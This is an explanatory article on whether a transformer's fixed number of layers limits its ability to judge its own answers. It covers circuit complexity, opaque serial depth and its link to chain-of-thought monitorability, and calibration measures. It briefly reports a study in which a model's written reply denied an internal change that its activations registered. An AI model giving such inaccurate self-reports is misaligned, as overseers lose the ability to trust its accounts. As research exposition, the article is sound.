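# Limited serial depth as a constraint on a transformer's ability to monitor itself

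## How a transformer computes a token, and what self-monitoring means

Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in a computation in which each step needs the result of the one before. In a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all of today's leading language models, the number of layers limits this length for each token, or small piece of text, that the model produces. GPT-3, a model from 2020, uses the same 96 layers for the next word of a nursery rhyme as for the last digit of a long multiplication. It must finish any computation for that word or digit within those layers.

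People who use language models want them to detect their own errors. Judging an answer seems to come after producing it, so it seems to need extra steps, and a transformer has a limited number. Whether answering and judging compete for these steps depends on how information moves through the network.

### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 entries. It turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and keeps one vector for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. The vector at any layer is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything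 that earlier layers have added. Layer 40 can use a result from layer 10 unless a layer in between has cancelled it. The stream has limited room, however, because it has only hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, far fewer than the number of neurons that write to it.

A layer has two parts, attention and a small network called the MLP. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over only that position and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the position's vector. In an example from *The Token Not Taken* (2026), the vector at the last of three tokens combines information from "refund", "order" and "please". The MLP then works on each position separately.

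After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary and picks a token. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. The model then adds the chosen token to the input and begins the next pass.

### Up or to the right, never down

Write h(l, i) for the vector at position i after layer l. The work of a layer then fits in one line, which *Turbo Connection* (2026) gives in nearly this form:

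h(l, i) = Layer_l( h(l−1, i); h(l−1, 1), …, h(l−1, i−1) )

At layer l, a position can read only what it and the earlier positions held at layer l−1. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes this as movement on a grid, where information can go up or to the right but not down. In a transformer, a move to the right also uses up a layer, because attention reads from the layer below, so no path through a single pass can have more steps than there are layers.

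For example, suppose a model has three layers, is given a two-token prompt, and then writes tokens 3 and 4. At position 2, layer 2 computes an intermediate result, such as the country where a person was born. The table shows which layers and positions can use that result.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | no | can use it | can use it | can use it |
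| Layer 2 | no | result forms here | no | no |
| Layer 1 | no | no | no | no |
| Input | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 | token 4 |

Only the top layer has access to the country. Layers 1 and 2 at positions 3 and 4 do not, even though they run after it has been computed. If the result had formed in layer 3, no other cell in the grid could have used it. The top layer's output is used to choose the next token, and, as Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, a standard transformer does not store it.

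If the model writes the name of the country as token 3, the name returns to the bottom layer as the input at position 3, and all three layers at positions 3 and 4 can work on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) stresses that this is the only route from higher layers to lower ones, which is why models that reason in writing before they answer can take more steps than models that do not. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, according to *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026), while the vector it replaces holds thousands of numbers.

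Not all neural networks have this restriction. In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) pointed out that a layer cannot use the higher-level results of earlier positions, even though the model has computed them, and they built a variant that can. Wang and colleagues and Tirosh and colleagues have since trained feedback models with a billion parameters. Standard transformers keep the restriction because it lets them train on all positions of a text in parallel.

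The restriction measurably hurts performance on some questions that take two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where a person was born. A model sometimes identifies the country so late that too few layers remain to find the capital. In a 2024 experiment cited by Tirosh and colleagues, Biran and colleagues fed the late result back into an earlier layer, which corrected up to 66% of the failures. Self-assessment may fail in the same way if a model reaches its answer too late for the remaining layers to check it.

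The rightward moves still matter, because later positions can read the intermediate states of earlier ones as well as their tokens. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) planted concepts in the internal states of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the earlier part of a text. They found clear signs of detection in the residual stream at later positions, even when the model's written reply denied that anything had happened.

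### Depth and width

Depth is the number of steps that must happen in sequence, and width is the amount of work that happens at the same time. Transformers are very wide. In a single layer, attention can compare a word with thousands of earlier words, and does so for every position at once. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer prompt adds width but no depth.

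Width does not help much with some tasks that look easy. Fan and colleagues trained a transformer to say where a walker ends up after 100 moves on a small grid (forward, turn left, turn right). A person could do this by moving a finger along the grid. The transformer reached 68% accuracy, while the variant with feedback reached 100%. The transformer struggled because the effect of each move depends on which way the walker is facing after all the earlier moves. On short programs with three variables to track, a four-layer transformer scored 33.7% and an eight-layer one 47.4%, compared with 99.1% with feedback.

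Extra training is a poor substitute for missing depth. Tirosh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to track a series of reshufflings of five objects. Even with eight times the training, the models solved only series of up to six shuffles and performed at chance from twelve on. Models in real use have many more layers and reach their limit on much longer series. Circuit theory is used to determine how long those series can be and how many steps a "layer" contains.

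### What counts as self-monitoring

Self-assessment is a model's estimate of whether its own answer is correct. Self-monitoring is the broader ability to detect and report facts about one's own processing, such as that an answer was a guess or that someone has tampered with the network's internal activations. Researchers often call both metacognition, a term from psychology. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Metacognition in LLMs* and find no agreed definition of the term for language models. They distinguish monitoring, which is forming the judgement, from control, which is acting on it by changing strategy or effort. The concern about limited serial depth is about monitoring.

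An accurate self-report doesn't prove that a model monitors itself if an observer could make the same report from the model's output. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives an example. After writing a sentence, a language model can tell whether its sampling temperature (the setting for how randomly it picks tokens) was high or low. A different model that reads the same sentence guesses the temperature just as well, so the first model need not have used any information about its internal state. By contrast, a person can know they are hungry without observing their own behaviour.

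Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's report on its own state to be genuine. The report must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state it describes, and that dependence must run inside the network rather than through the model's reading of its own output. It must also come from an internal representation of the state, rather than being the state's direct effect on the next word. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this last condition. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, also require it, calling it second-order computation, and conclude that nobody has yet shown it. In their example, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be very reliable but would not count as monitoring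 in their sense.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence for weaker claims of inside access as well. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that a model's judgements about grammar tracked the probabilities it assigns to sentences no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

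These disputes bear on depth because the stricter notions of self-monitoring probably require more serial steps. First-order confidence comes from the same signal that chose the answer, such as the top token's lead over the others, so it needs hardly any extra steps. Second-order confidence comes from a separate evaluation, which can't begin until there is an answer to evaluate. Lindsey's third condition matters too, because it excludes a model that rereads what it wrote, and rereading is how a transformer gets more depth. Self-assessment in the practical sense allows rereading, since a correct estimate counts however the model reached it.

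### Ten answers, scored

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list token probabilities, statements in words ("I am 80% sure") and behaviour such as hedging as ways a model can express confidence, and warn that a model can be good at one and bad at another. Researchers can also estimate confidence from a model's activations. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads some property, here correctness, from the activations while the model stays unchanged. They can also add a confidence head, a usually small output that makes the same prediction from the activations but becomes part of the model.

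Suppose a model gives ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and we measure its confidence in three ways. The model's stated confidence is 90% for five answers, four of which are right, and 60% for the other five, three of which are right. A confidence head has learned only the average accuracy, so it outputs 0.7 every time. A probe gives 0.95 to each right answer and 0.85 to each wrong one.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

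ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) calculates expected calibration error (ECE) with ten equal bins. The verbal claims of 90% and 60% fall into separate bins. Accuracy in the 90% bin is 0.8, which leaves a gap of 0.1, and accuracy in the 60% bin is 0.6, which leaves no gap. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.05.

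Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is measured by AUROC, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains as the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that ties count as half. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. In the verbal claims, confidence is higher for the right answer in 8 pairs, equal in 10 and lower in 3, so the AUROC is (8 + 5)/21, or 0.62.

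| Source of confidence | ECE (0 is best) | AUROC (1 is best) | Brier score (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words: 90% or 60% | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Head: always 0.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Probe: 0.95 or 0.85 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.22 |

The head has perfect calibration and is useless for picking out errors, a degenerate case that *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) also flags. The probe picks out every error while making wild claims about the wrong answers. The Brier score, the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, mixes the two qualities and here barely tells the three sources apart. (Ten answers are far too few for a real ECE, which also shifts with the choice of bins.)

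Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think AUROC is the less useful measure in deployment, where people act on the confidence they are given. It is the more useful one for the question of depth, because if self-assessment needs layers, it needs them to get information about which answers are wrong. The head has none of that information, and no rescaling could supply it. The probe's calibration, however, could be corrected by a fixed rescaling that turns 0.95 into 1 and 0.85 into 0.

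A probe leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot harm the answers, but its success shows only that the information is present in the activations. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes on an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence. A head trained together with the model can change the layers beneath it, which may make the answers worse. Developers' own publications are little help in checking this. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

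### The question and four answers to it

Suppose a model has L layers, forms its answer by layer k, and needs m more layers to judge that answer. If k + m is larger than L, the judgement does not fit into the same forward pass. Would the model then have to produce a worse answer in fewer layers to leave enough layers to judge it well?

The sum rests on the assumptions that judging has to wait for the finished answer, that it takes many layers, and that it has to happen before the model writes anything down. Few authors have put the question in quite this way, so the four views below draw partly on research done for other purposes.

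- Answering and self-assessment compete for layers, so that a model which judges itself better within one pass will answer worse.
- Judging an answer needs little extra depth, because the activations that produced the answer already contain most of what the judgement requires.
- Later tokens supply the missing steps, since the model can read its written answer back in and spend a fresh pass through all its layers on judging it.
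- Training causes whatever trade-off there is, by rewarding right answers and neglecting accurate confidence, and the number of layers has little to do with it.

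## What is proved about one forward pass

All four views accept that a single forward pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps. Complexity theorists, who classify problems by the resources needed to solve them, have proved theorems about this limit. They translate the transformer into a circuit of simple gates, work out how deep the circuit is, and look for problems that no circuit of that depth can solve.

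### Circuits and their depth

A circuit is a network of gates without loops. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A NOT gate flips a single bit. A circuit's size is the number of gates it has, and its depth is the largest number of gates a signal can pass through on its way to the output. If every gate fired as soon as its inputs arrived, the depth would be the running time.

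One circuit accepts inputs of one length only, so theorists study families that contain a circuit for every length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. Polynomial size means that the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. Constant depth means that the same limit on depth holds for n = 10 and for n = 10 million. He and colleagues compare three classes of problems, all with circuits of polynomial size:

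| Class | Gates | Depth | Includes | Excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | AND, OR, NOT with any number of inputs | constant | adding two numbers | parity, majority |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority | constant | counting, multiplication, sorting, parity | unknown for many problems |
| NC1 | AND, OR, NOT with at most two inputs | grows as log n | everything in TC0, evaluating logical formulas | |

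The parity problem is to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. AC0 circuits provably cannot compute parity. Adding majority gates makes it easy, because they can be used to count the 1s.

The depth needed to combine eight inputs depends on the method. Combining them one at a time takes depth 7. Combining them in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes depth 3 (log₂ 8). A single gate with eight inputs has depth 1, but it works only if the answer depends on counts and not on order.

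### Why a transformer falls in TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a TC0 circuit can compute anything a transformer can compute in one forward pass. They assume logarithmic precision, meaning that each value in the network takes at most c log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens and c is a constant. For a text of 100,000 tokens, log₂ n is about 17, and real models store each number in 16 or 32 bits, so the assumption is plausible.

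Their main tool is a lookup table. A function that takes c log n bits has only 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs. A circuit can contain one AND gate to recognise each of them and a set of OR gates to output the stored results. Together with the NOT gates this gives a depth of 3, however complicated the function is. Merrill and Sabharwal use such tables to build each layer in five steps:

1. Score how relevant each position is to position i. All comparisons happen at once, at depth 3.
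2. Add up the scores. Threshold gates, a close relative of majority gates, can add n numbers in some constant depth, written d⊕.
3. Divide each score by the total and multiply it by the vector it belongs to, at depth 3.
4. Add up the weighted vectors, again at depth d⊕.
5. Combine the sum with the old vector at position i, which covers the work of the MLP, at depth 3.

A layer therefore has depth 9 + 2d⊕. Turning the tokens into vectors takes another 3, so the whole pass has

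depth = 3 + (9 + 2d⊕) × number of layers.

For GPT-3's 96 layers, this comes to 867 + 192 d⊕. Text length does not appear in the formula, so a longer prompt adds width but no depth.

Since a lookup table can hold any function, the theorem covers every possible setting of the weights, including any that training could produce. But the table makes the circuit enormous. A vector of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each has 2^16000 possible values, and the table needs a gate for each one. The circuit's size is polynomial in n only because the proof treats the model's width as fixed. The proof establishes how depth grows with the input and isn't meant as a practical circuit design.

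In practice, the number of bits of precision stays fixed as the text grows, which changes the result somewhat. Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a transformer then falls into the weaker class AC0, which does not include parity. But when He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on parity, with the correct running answer as the target at every position, 15 of 18 training runs reached at least 99.7% accuracy in a single pass. At the lengths they tried, up to 256 bits, logarithmic precision seems to be the better description. It is also the more cautious assumption for proving limits, because it allows the transformer more ability.

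Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that the weakness is a consequence of training in parallel, and that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff and present it as speculation.

### Rearranging five cups

To show that the limit matters, theorists need a problem outside TC0. Their usual candidate involves rearranging five objects. Suppose there are five cups in a row, A B C D E. One instruction moves the third cup to the front, which gives C A B D E. Another then moves the last cup to the middle, which gives C A E B D. The same two instructions in the opposite order give E A B C D, so their order matters.

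There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Sixty of them, including the two above, consist of an even number of swaps, and these 60 form the group A5. In the word problem of A5, the input is a list of n of these rearrangements, and the task is to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing them all in order. The reshuffling task that Tirosh and colleagues' two-layer transformers failed is of this type.

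Carrying out the instructions one by one takes n − 1 steps. Merging them in a tree, first neighbouring instructions into pairs and then the pairs with each other, takes only about log₂ n rounds, so the word problem of A5 is in NC1. It is not known whether constant depth is enough.

Constant depth is enough for some groups. Adding minutes on a clock face also uses a group of 60 elements, but the order of addition doesn't matter, so a circuit can add everything at once. Constant depth is also enough for solvable groups, which can be broken down into parts where order doesn't matter. A5 can't be broken down this way. Barrington proved in 1989 that its word problem is as hard as any problem in NC1, so a TC0 circuit for it would yield TC0 circuits for everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal.

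Most complexity theorists believe that TC0 and NC1 are not equal, but the question was still open when He and colleagues wrote in September 2026. AI systems have settled many old problems since then. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results from an unreleased OpenAI model as of 7 October, has 40 headings in theoretical computer science, but none for a separation of TC0 from NC1.

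Merrill and Sabharwal's upper bound, which places one pass of a transformer in TC0, holds whether or not TC0 equals NC1. But the claim that one pass cannot solve the word problem of A5 for long lists assumes that the two classes differ. If someone proved TC0 = NC1, some circuit of constant depth would solve the problem, although a transformer might still never learn that circuit. Merrill and Sabharwal's own examples of tasks out of reach, such as solving systems of linear equations exactly, rest on similar assumptions about other complexity classes.

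### The ceiling of a task

A problem can lie outside TC0 because of a few rare inputs, and a model that fails only on those would seem perfect to its users. He and colleagues therefore measure how often a shallow circuit can be right. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of a given depth d and size n^s can reach on inputs drawn from a given distribution:

ceiling(d, s) = max over circuits of depth ≤ d and size ≤ n^s of P(output is correct)

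Depth and size have to be fixed in advance, because for any single input length a large enough lookup table could answer every input correctly. The ceiling on shallow circuits' accuracy defines three degrees of seriality. A task is inherently serial if no shallow circuit gets every input right. It is average-case serial if, as inputs grow longer, every shallow circuit still gets at least a fixed share of them wrong. It is maximally serial if shallow circuits do no better than guessing. A task that meets one definition also meets the ones before it.

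Word problems supply an example for each degree. All entries below the first row assume that TC0 and NC1 differ.

| Task | Ceiling for long lists | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Adding minutes on a clock face | 1 | not serial |
| A5, when almost every list has at most three instructions that move anything | close to 1 | inherently serial |
| All 120 rearrangements, drawn at random | 1/60, twice the rate of guessing | average-case serial |
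| A5, drawn at random | 1/60, the rate of guessing | maximally serial |

In the second row, a circuit can pick out the few instructions that move a cup and look up the result. In the third row, it can count the instructions that consist of an odd number of swaps. This count narrows the answer to half of the 120 rearrangements, which raises the circuit's chance of guessing correctly from one in 120 to one in 60. He and his colleagues call such partial solutions shortcuts, and there are none when the instructions are drawn at random from A5.

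The proof for that last case, which builds on work by Miles and Viola from 2013, shows how a failure on a few inputs becomes a failure on nearly all of them. Suppose a shallow circuit did slightly better than guessing on random lists. Take any list g₁, …, gₙ, however difficult, draw random elements h₀, …, hₙ from A5, and replace each gᵢ by

hᵢ₋₁⁻¹ gᵢ hᵢ

In the product of the new list, every h in the middle meets its own inverse and cancels, which leaves h₀⁻¹ (g₁ ⋯ gₙ) hₙ. The new list is perfectly random, so the circuit keeps its small advantage on it. Multiplying its output by h₀ on the left and hₙ⁻¹ on the right turns it into an answer for the original list. One can do this with many random scramblings side by side, which adds width but hardly any depth, and the pattern of answers reveals the right one. The result would be a shallow circuit that solves every list, and TC0 would equal NC1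 after all. (Strictly, He and colleagues assume that shallow circuits fail at every sufficiently large length, which is slightly more than TC0 ≠ NC1.)

He and colleagues also prove a lemma about running a model more than once. If a procedure runs the model a fixed number of times, feeding the output of each pass into the next, the depths add up. Three passes through 60 layers have a depth of 180 layers, which is still constant, so the combined circuit is shallow and the ceiling applies. The same holds if the output passed along is vectors instead of tokens. The lemma stops applying only when the number of passes grows with the input, which is why a long chain of thought can lift a model above the ceiling.

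### Where small models fail

He and colleagues tested the theory on transformers with two, four and eight layers, trained from scratch on lists of random elements of A5. The models had to give the answer in one pass, without writing anything down first. The researchers used the correct running product at every position as a training target, so that a lack of guidance could not explain a failure. They measured how far into the list a model could follow the product with at least 90% accuracy.

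| Layers | Elements followed | Elements per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 8 | 4 |
| 4 | about 30 | 7.5 |
| 8 | about 110 | 14 |

These spans hardly changed when the lists got longer. Accuracy on the final answer collapsed at 16 elements with two layers and at 64 with four, while the eight-layer model still got 88.6% right at 64. Models that wrote out each running product before answering solved lists of every length up to 128.

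Each time the number of layers doubled, the span grew almost fourfold. Three depths are too few to establish a law, but they rule out the idea that each layer performs one step of the task. Like the tree, a layer can merge many neighbouring elements at once, and deeper models made better use of this.

The theory predicts the collapse on A5, but a collapse alone doesn't prove that a task is serial, because training often stops far below the ceiling on what it can achieve. He and colleagues also trained models on a solvable group with 60 elements whose ceiling is 1. On sequences of 128 elements, these models were right only a quarter of the time. They had learned to narrow the answer down to four candidates, which takes only counting, but never learned the circuit for choosing among them. Models trained only on the final answer learned practically nothing on any of the groups, not even how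 to add eight numbers on the clock face.

### Counting the steps in a real model

TC0 is too coarse to compare two real models, since both have constant depth. The number of layers is not much better, because designers can divide the same computation into layers in different ways. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count elementary operations instead. They define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a system can do without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written token. In an ordinary language model, where every token counts as interpretable, this is the depth of one forward pass.

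The gates in these circuits work on fixed-precision floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually store decimals, rather than on single bits. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a function to one, and every gate counts as one step. Adding many values takes a tree of gates, so a sum of four values has depth 2 and a sum of 1,024 has depth 10.

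Their first example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which takes 1 + 1 = 2 steps.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four values by weights, adds them up and applies the activation function, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- The output multiplies four values by weights and adds them up, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

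The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, for a network that most people would describe as having two or three layers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at the longest text each model accepts.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
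| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

That is between 170 and 190 steps per layer, but few of them resemble steps of reasoning. Most layers of the 1B model attend only to the last 512 tokens and have a depth of 169. Of these steps, 71 are for attention, 28 are for the MLP, 68 are for normalisation, which rescales the vectors to control their size, and two are for adding results to the residual stream. A model with 4,490 elementary steps can therefore carry out far fewer than 4,490 steps of an argument.

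For the 1B model, the full formula is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the text adds eight steps, because a tree of two-input gates needs another level each time the number of inputs doubles. It would add none in TC0, where a gate can take any number of inputs. Length has little effect in either approach. With two-input gates, going from 1,000 tokens to 32,000 adds about 40 steps, less than one per cent.

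All these figures are upper bounds, because the definition refers to the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function, and nobody knows how to find that circuit for a large network. It is hard to tell how loose the bounds are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' automatic calculator gives a looser bound of 5,728 for the 1B model because it misses some ways of merging operations that they spotted by hand, and they may have missed others.

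### From growing inputs to a given model

The theorems about TC0 describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so they do not establish whether a model with 60 layers can answer a 30-word question and judge its answer in the same pass. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a transformer may easily solve the hard problems on their list when the input is short. The degrees of seriality have the same limitation, and where they concern average accuracy, they also depend on which inputs the model receives.

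A more basic difficulty is that the theory cannot measure what answering loses when judging uses some of the layers, which is the loss in dispute. If judging took up half of the 60 layers, the answer would have to come from the other 30. But 30 is a constant just as 60 is, so the answer would still lie in TC0.

Real models can also run short of layers well before they reach any of these limits, as their failures on two-step questions show. Those failures relate to where in the network a trained model stores its facts, and the theorems imply nothing about that.

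None of the theorems is about self-assessment. Applying them to it would mean treating the judgment of an answer as a separate task, with its own inputs and its own limit on how hard a problem one forward pass can handle. That limit could be higher than the one for answering, since checking an answer sometimes takes fewer serial steps than finding it.

The experiments with small models give a better idea of how far judging might reduce the number of rearrangements a model can follow. An eight-layer transformer followed about 110, and a four-layer one about 30. If judging occupied the last four layers of an eight-layer model, and the first four did no better than a four-layer model, the number would fall by almost three quarters. He and colleagues did not train a model to do both jobs, so their results leave open whether judging would need four layers of its own, one, or none.

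## The view that answering and self-assessment compete for layers

If a model has to finish an answer before assessing it in the same forward pass, the assessment can use only the layers after the one where the answer is formed. If too few layers remain, the model has to either form its answer earlier, which probably makes the answer worse, or assess it badly. Few researchers have explicitly argued this about self-assessment. The case for it rests on measurements of the layer at which answers stop changing, an experiment with two-step factual questions, and a study of small models that check sums. Some researchers do explicitly defend the more radical claim that a model cannot introspect at all within a single pass.

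### The layer budget

If the answer settles after a layers and the judge needs j more, one pass through a model with L layers is enough only if

a + j ≤ L

Take a model with 40 layers and a judge that needs eight.

| | Easier question | Harder question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer settles at layer | 30 | 38 |
| Layers left for the judge | 10 | 2 |
| Layers the judge needs | 8 | 8 |
| a + j | 38 | 46 |
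| Fits into 40 layers | yes | no |

The model must reach an answer by layer 32 to have enough layers left to judge it fully. On the harder question, it would not finish answering until layer 38. It could judge the unfinished answer it has at layer 32, or finish answering and have only two layers left for judging. Two layers may be enough to register how far the top candidate leads the others, but probably not to check the answer.

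The model also makes most of its mistakes on harder questions. Suppose it gets four of 80 easier questions wrong and ten of 20 harder ones. The judge has enough layers to assess 80 of the 100 answers, but only four of the 14 errors.

The argument makes two testable predictions. Within one forward pass, a model should assess its answers less accurately when they settle in late layers than when they settle in early ones, even if it gets both kinds right equally often. Training that makes answers settle earlier should make the assessments more accurate and the answers less accurate. The argument fails if the model can compute the assessment in parallel with the answer, or if the assessment needs only a layer or two.

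### When an answer settles

Researchers usually measure a with the logit lens. It takes the model's last step, which converts a vector into token probabilities, and applies it to vectors from lower layers. The result is the token the model would have ranked highest if it had stopped at that layer.

In *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, Hu (2026) applied the lens to six open models with 7 to 21 billion parameters. For each generated token, Hu recorded the layer after which the leading candidate no longer changed. In five of the six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the top quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in a base Llama model to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model from OpenAI. That model has 24 layers, and its median token settled at 87% of the depth, leaving about three layers for self-assessment. If self-assessment took over the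 top quarter of the layers, up to 85% of the model's tokens could change.

However, most tokens are not answers, and some kinds settle much later than others. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) read predictions from the intermediate layers of four older models, using a lens with a trained correction for each layer. Punctuation and words such as "the" appeared earlier than nouns and verbs. On multiple-choice questions, the permitted options rose to the top of the ranking in roughly the first half of the layers, and the models chose among them in the second half. When Pythia-6.9B had to label texts as positive or negative, "positive" was on average the leading candidate until the last layer, so a self-assessment that had to wait for the label would have no layers left.

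Reasoning models show a similar pattern. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines a 36-layer model answering a graduate-level science question. Words like "and" and "is" settle early, while the results after a plus or equals sign and the answer itself settle deep in the network. The paper also compares the accuracy of responses with how many of their tokens settled in roughly the deepest 15% of layers, across eight model variants and four benchmarks. The correlation was positive in 30 of the 32 combinations and averaged 0.69, although each correlation was calculated from only five groups of responses.

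Here, responses with more late-settling tokens were more often right. This supports the idea that the top layers do useful work on the answer, in which case using them for self-assessment instead would make answers worse. But it weakens another part of the argument, because the limit on layers is most worrying if late-settling answers are the most likely to be wrong.

The idea that harder questions settle later has weaker support than the idea that answers settle late. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much this changed later computations. They compared mathematics problems of different difficulty and factual questions with different numbers of steps, using 20 examples at each level. The model did not use deeper layers for the harder problems than for the easier ones. They measured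 effects on later positions in the text, so their finding does not directly contradict the lens results. But if difficulty does not affect a, the judge has the same number of layers for every question, and would have too few either for all of them or for none.

Csordás and colleagues also found that the second half of the layers mostly refines the probabilities of the next token. The prediction depends on this refinement, so these layers could not simply be reassigned to self-assessment. However, an answer that does not rank first until layer 38 may have been in the residual stream in another form much earlier.

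Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found evidence of this in *Hopping Too Late*, a study of questions such as who is married to the performer of "Imagine". To find out what a vector contained, they inserted it into a separate prompt that led the model to describe it in words. When Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, answered correctly, they could first read the final answer this way at layer 13.5 on average. Individual layers began to promote that answer as the next token only around layer 27. A judge that could use the earlier form would have about 18 layers left instead of five. Logit lens measurements may therefore underestimate how many layers are available for self-assessment.

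### Running out of the right layers

The same study contains the closest published parallel to the layer-budget argument. Biran and colleagues selected questions that a model got wrong even though it answered correctly when asked for each of the two required facts separately. Copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one corrected between 32% and 66% of these failures, depending on the model and the vector's position. The researchers tried every pair of layers and counted a success if any pair worked, so a method that had to choose the layers in advance would do worse.

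"Hopping Too Late" suggests that a model sometimes fails because too few layers remain after it has identified John Lennon, or because those layers do not store his wife's name, even if earlier ones do. In four of the six models, the intermediate name (John Lennon in this example) appeared later in the failures than in the successes, with the largest relative delay in Llama 3 8B (layer 11.9 instead of 8.9). In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier, so lateness cannot be the whole explanation.

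For a judge, a + j ≤ L is therefore necessary but not sufficient, because the layers above the answer must also be able to judge it. A model with ten layers left after computing its answer could still fail if the layers that do its checking come earlier.

### Sums that arrive too late for the check

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) found this arrangement in four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The models were given short word problems with worked solutions and asked whether the reasoning was valid. In one type of problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. A solution might state that 5 + 8 = 16 and then conclude that she has 13 apples, or get the sum right and the conclusion wrong. The hardest solutions made the same error in both places, stating that 5 + 8 = 16 and concluding that Jane has 16 apples.

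The researchers scored the models on pairs. A model had to reject the faulty solution and also accept a version without the error.

| Model | Layers | Error in the sum only | Same error in sum and conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 28 | 60.53% | 12.39% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 98.99% | 3.37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 87.67% | 12.27% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 32 | 89.51% | 40.98% |

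Tossing a coin for each solution would get 25% of the pairs right. Three of the four models did worse than that on repeated errors. Yet all four gave the correct sum every time they had to complete the equation themselves.

To find out why, Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated how much each connection contributed to the verdict. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce it almost completely. Most of the important connections were in the middle layers, at the position of the conclusion. They included what the researchers call consistency heads, parts of the attention mechanism that respond when the digits of the stated sum match the digits of the conclusion. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, these heads are in layers 12 and 13. They respond to the match between the two 16s without checking whether 5 + 8 is 16.

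The researchers then ran the models on solutions with a repeated error, but replaced the attention patterns of a few consistency heads. They took the replacement patterns from a solution where only the sum was wrong and amplified them about threefold. All four models caught many more of the repeated errors.

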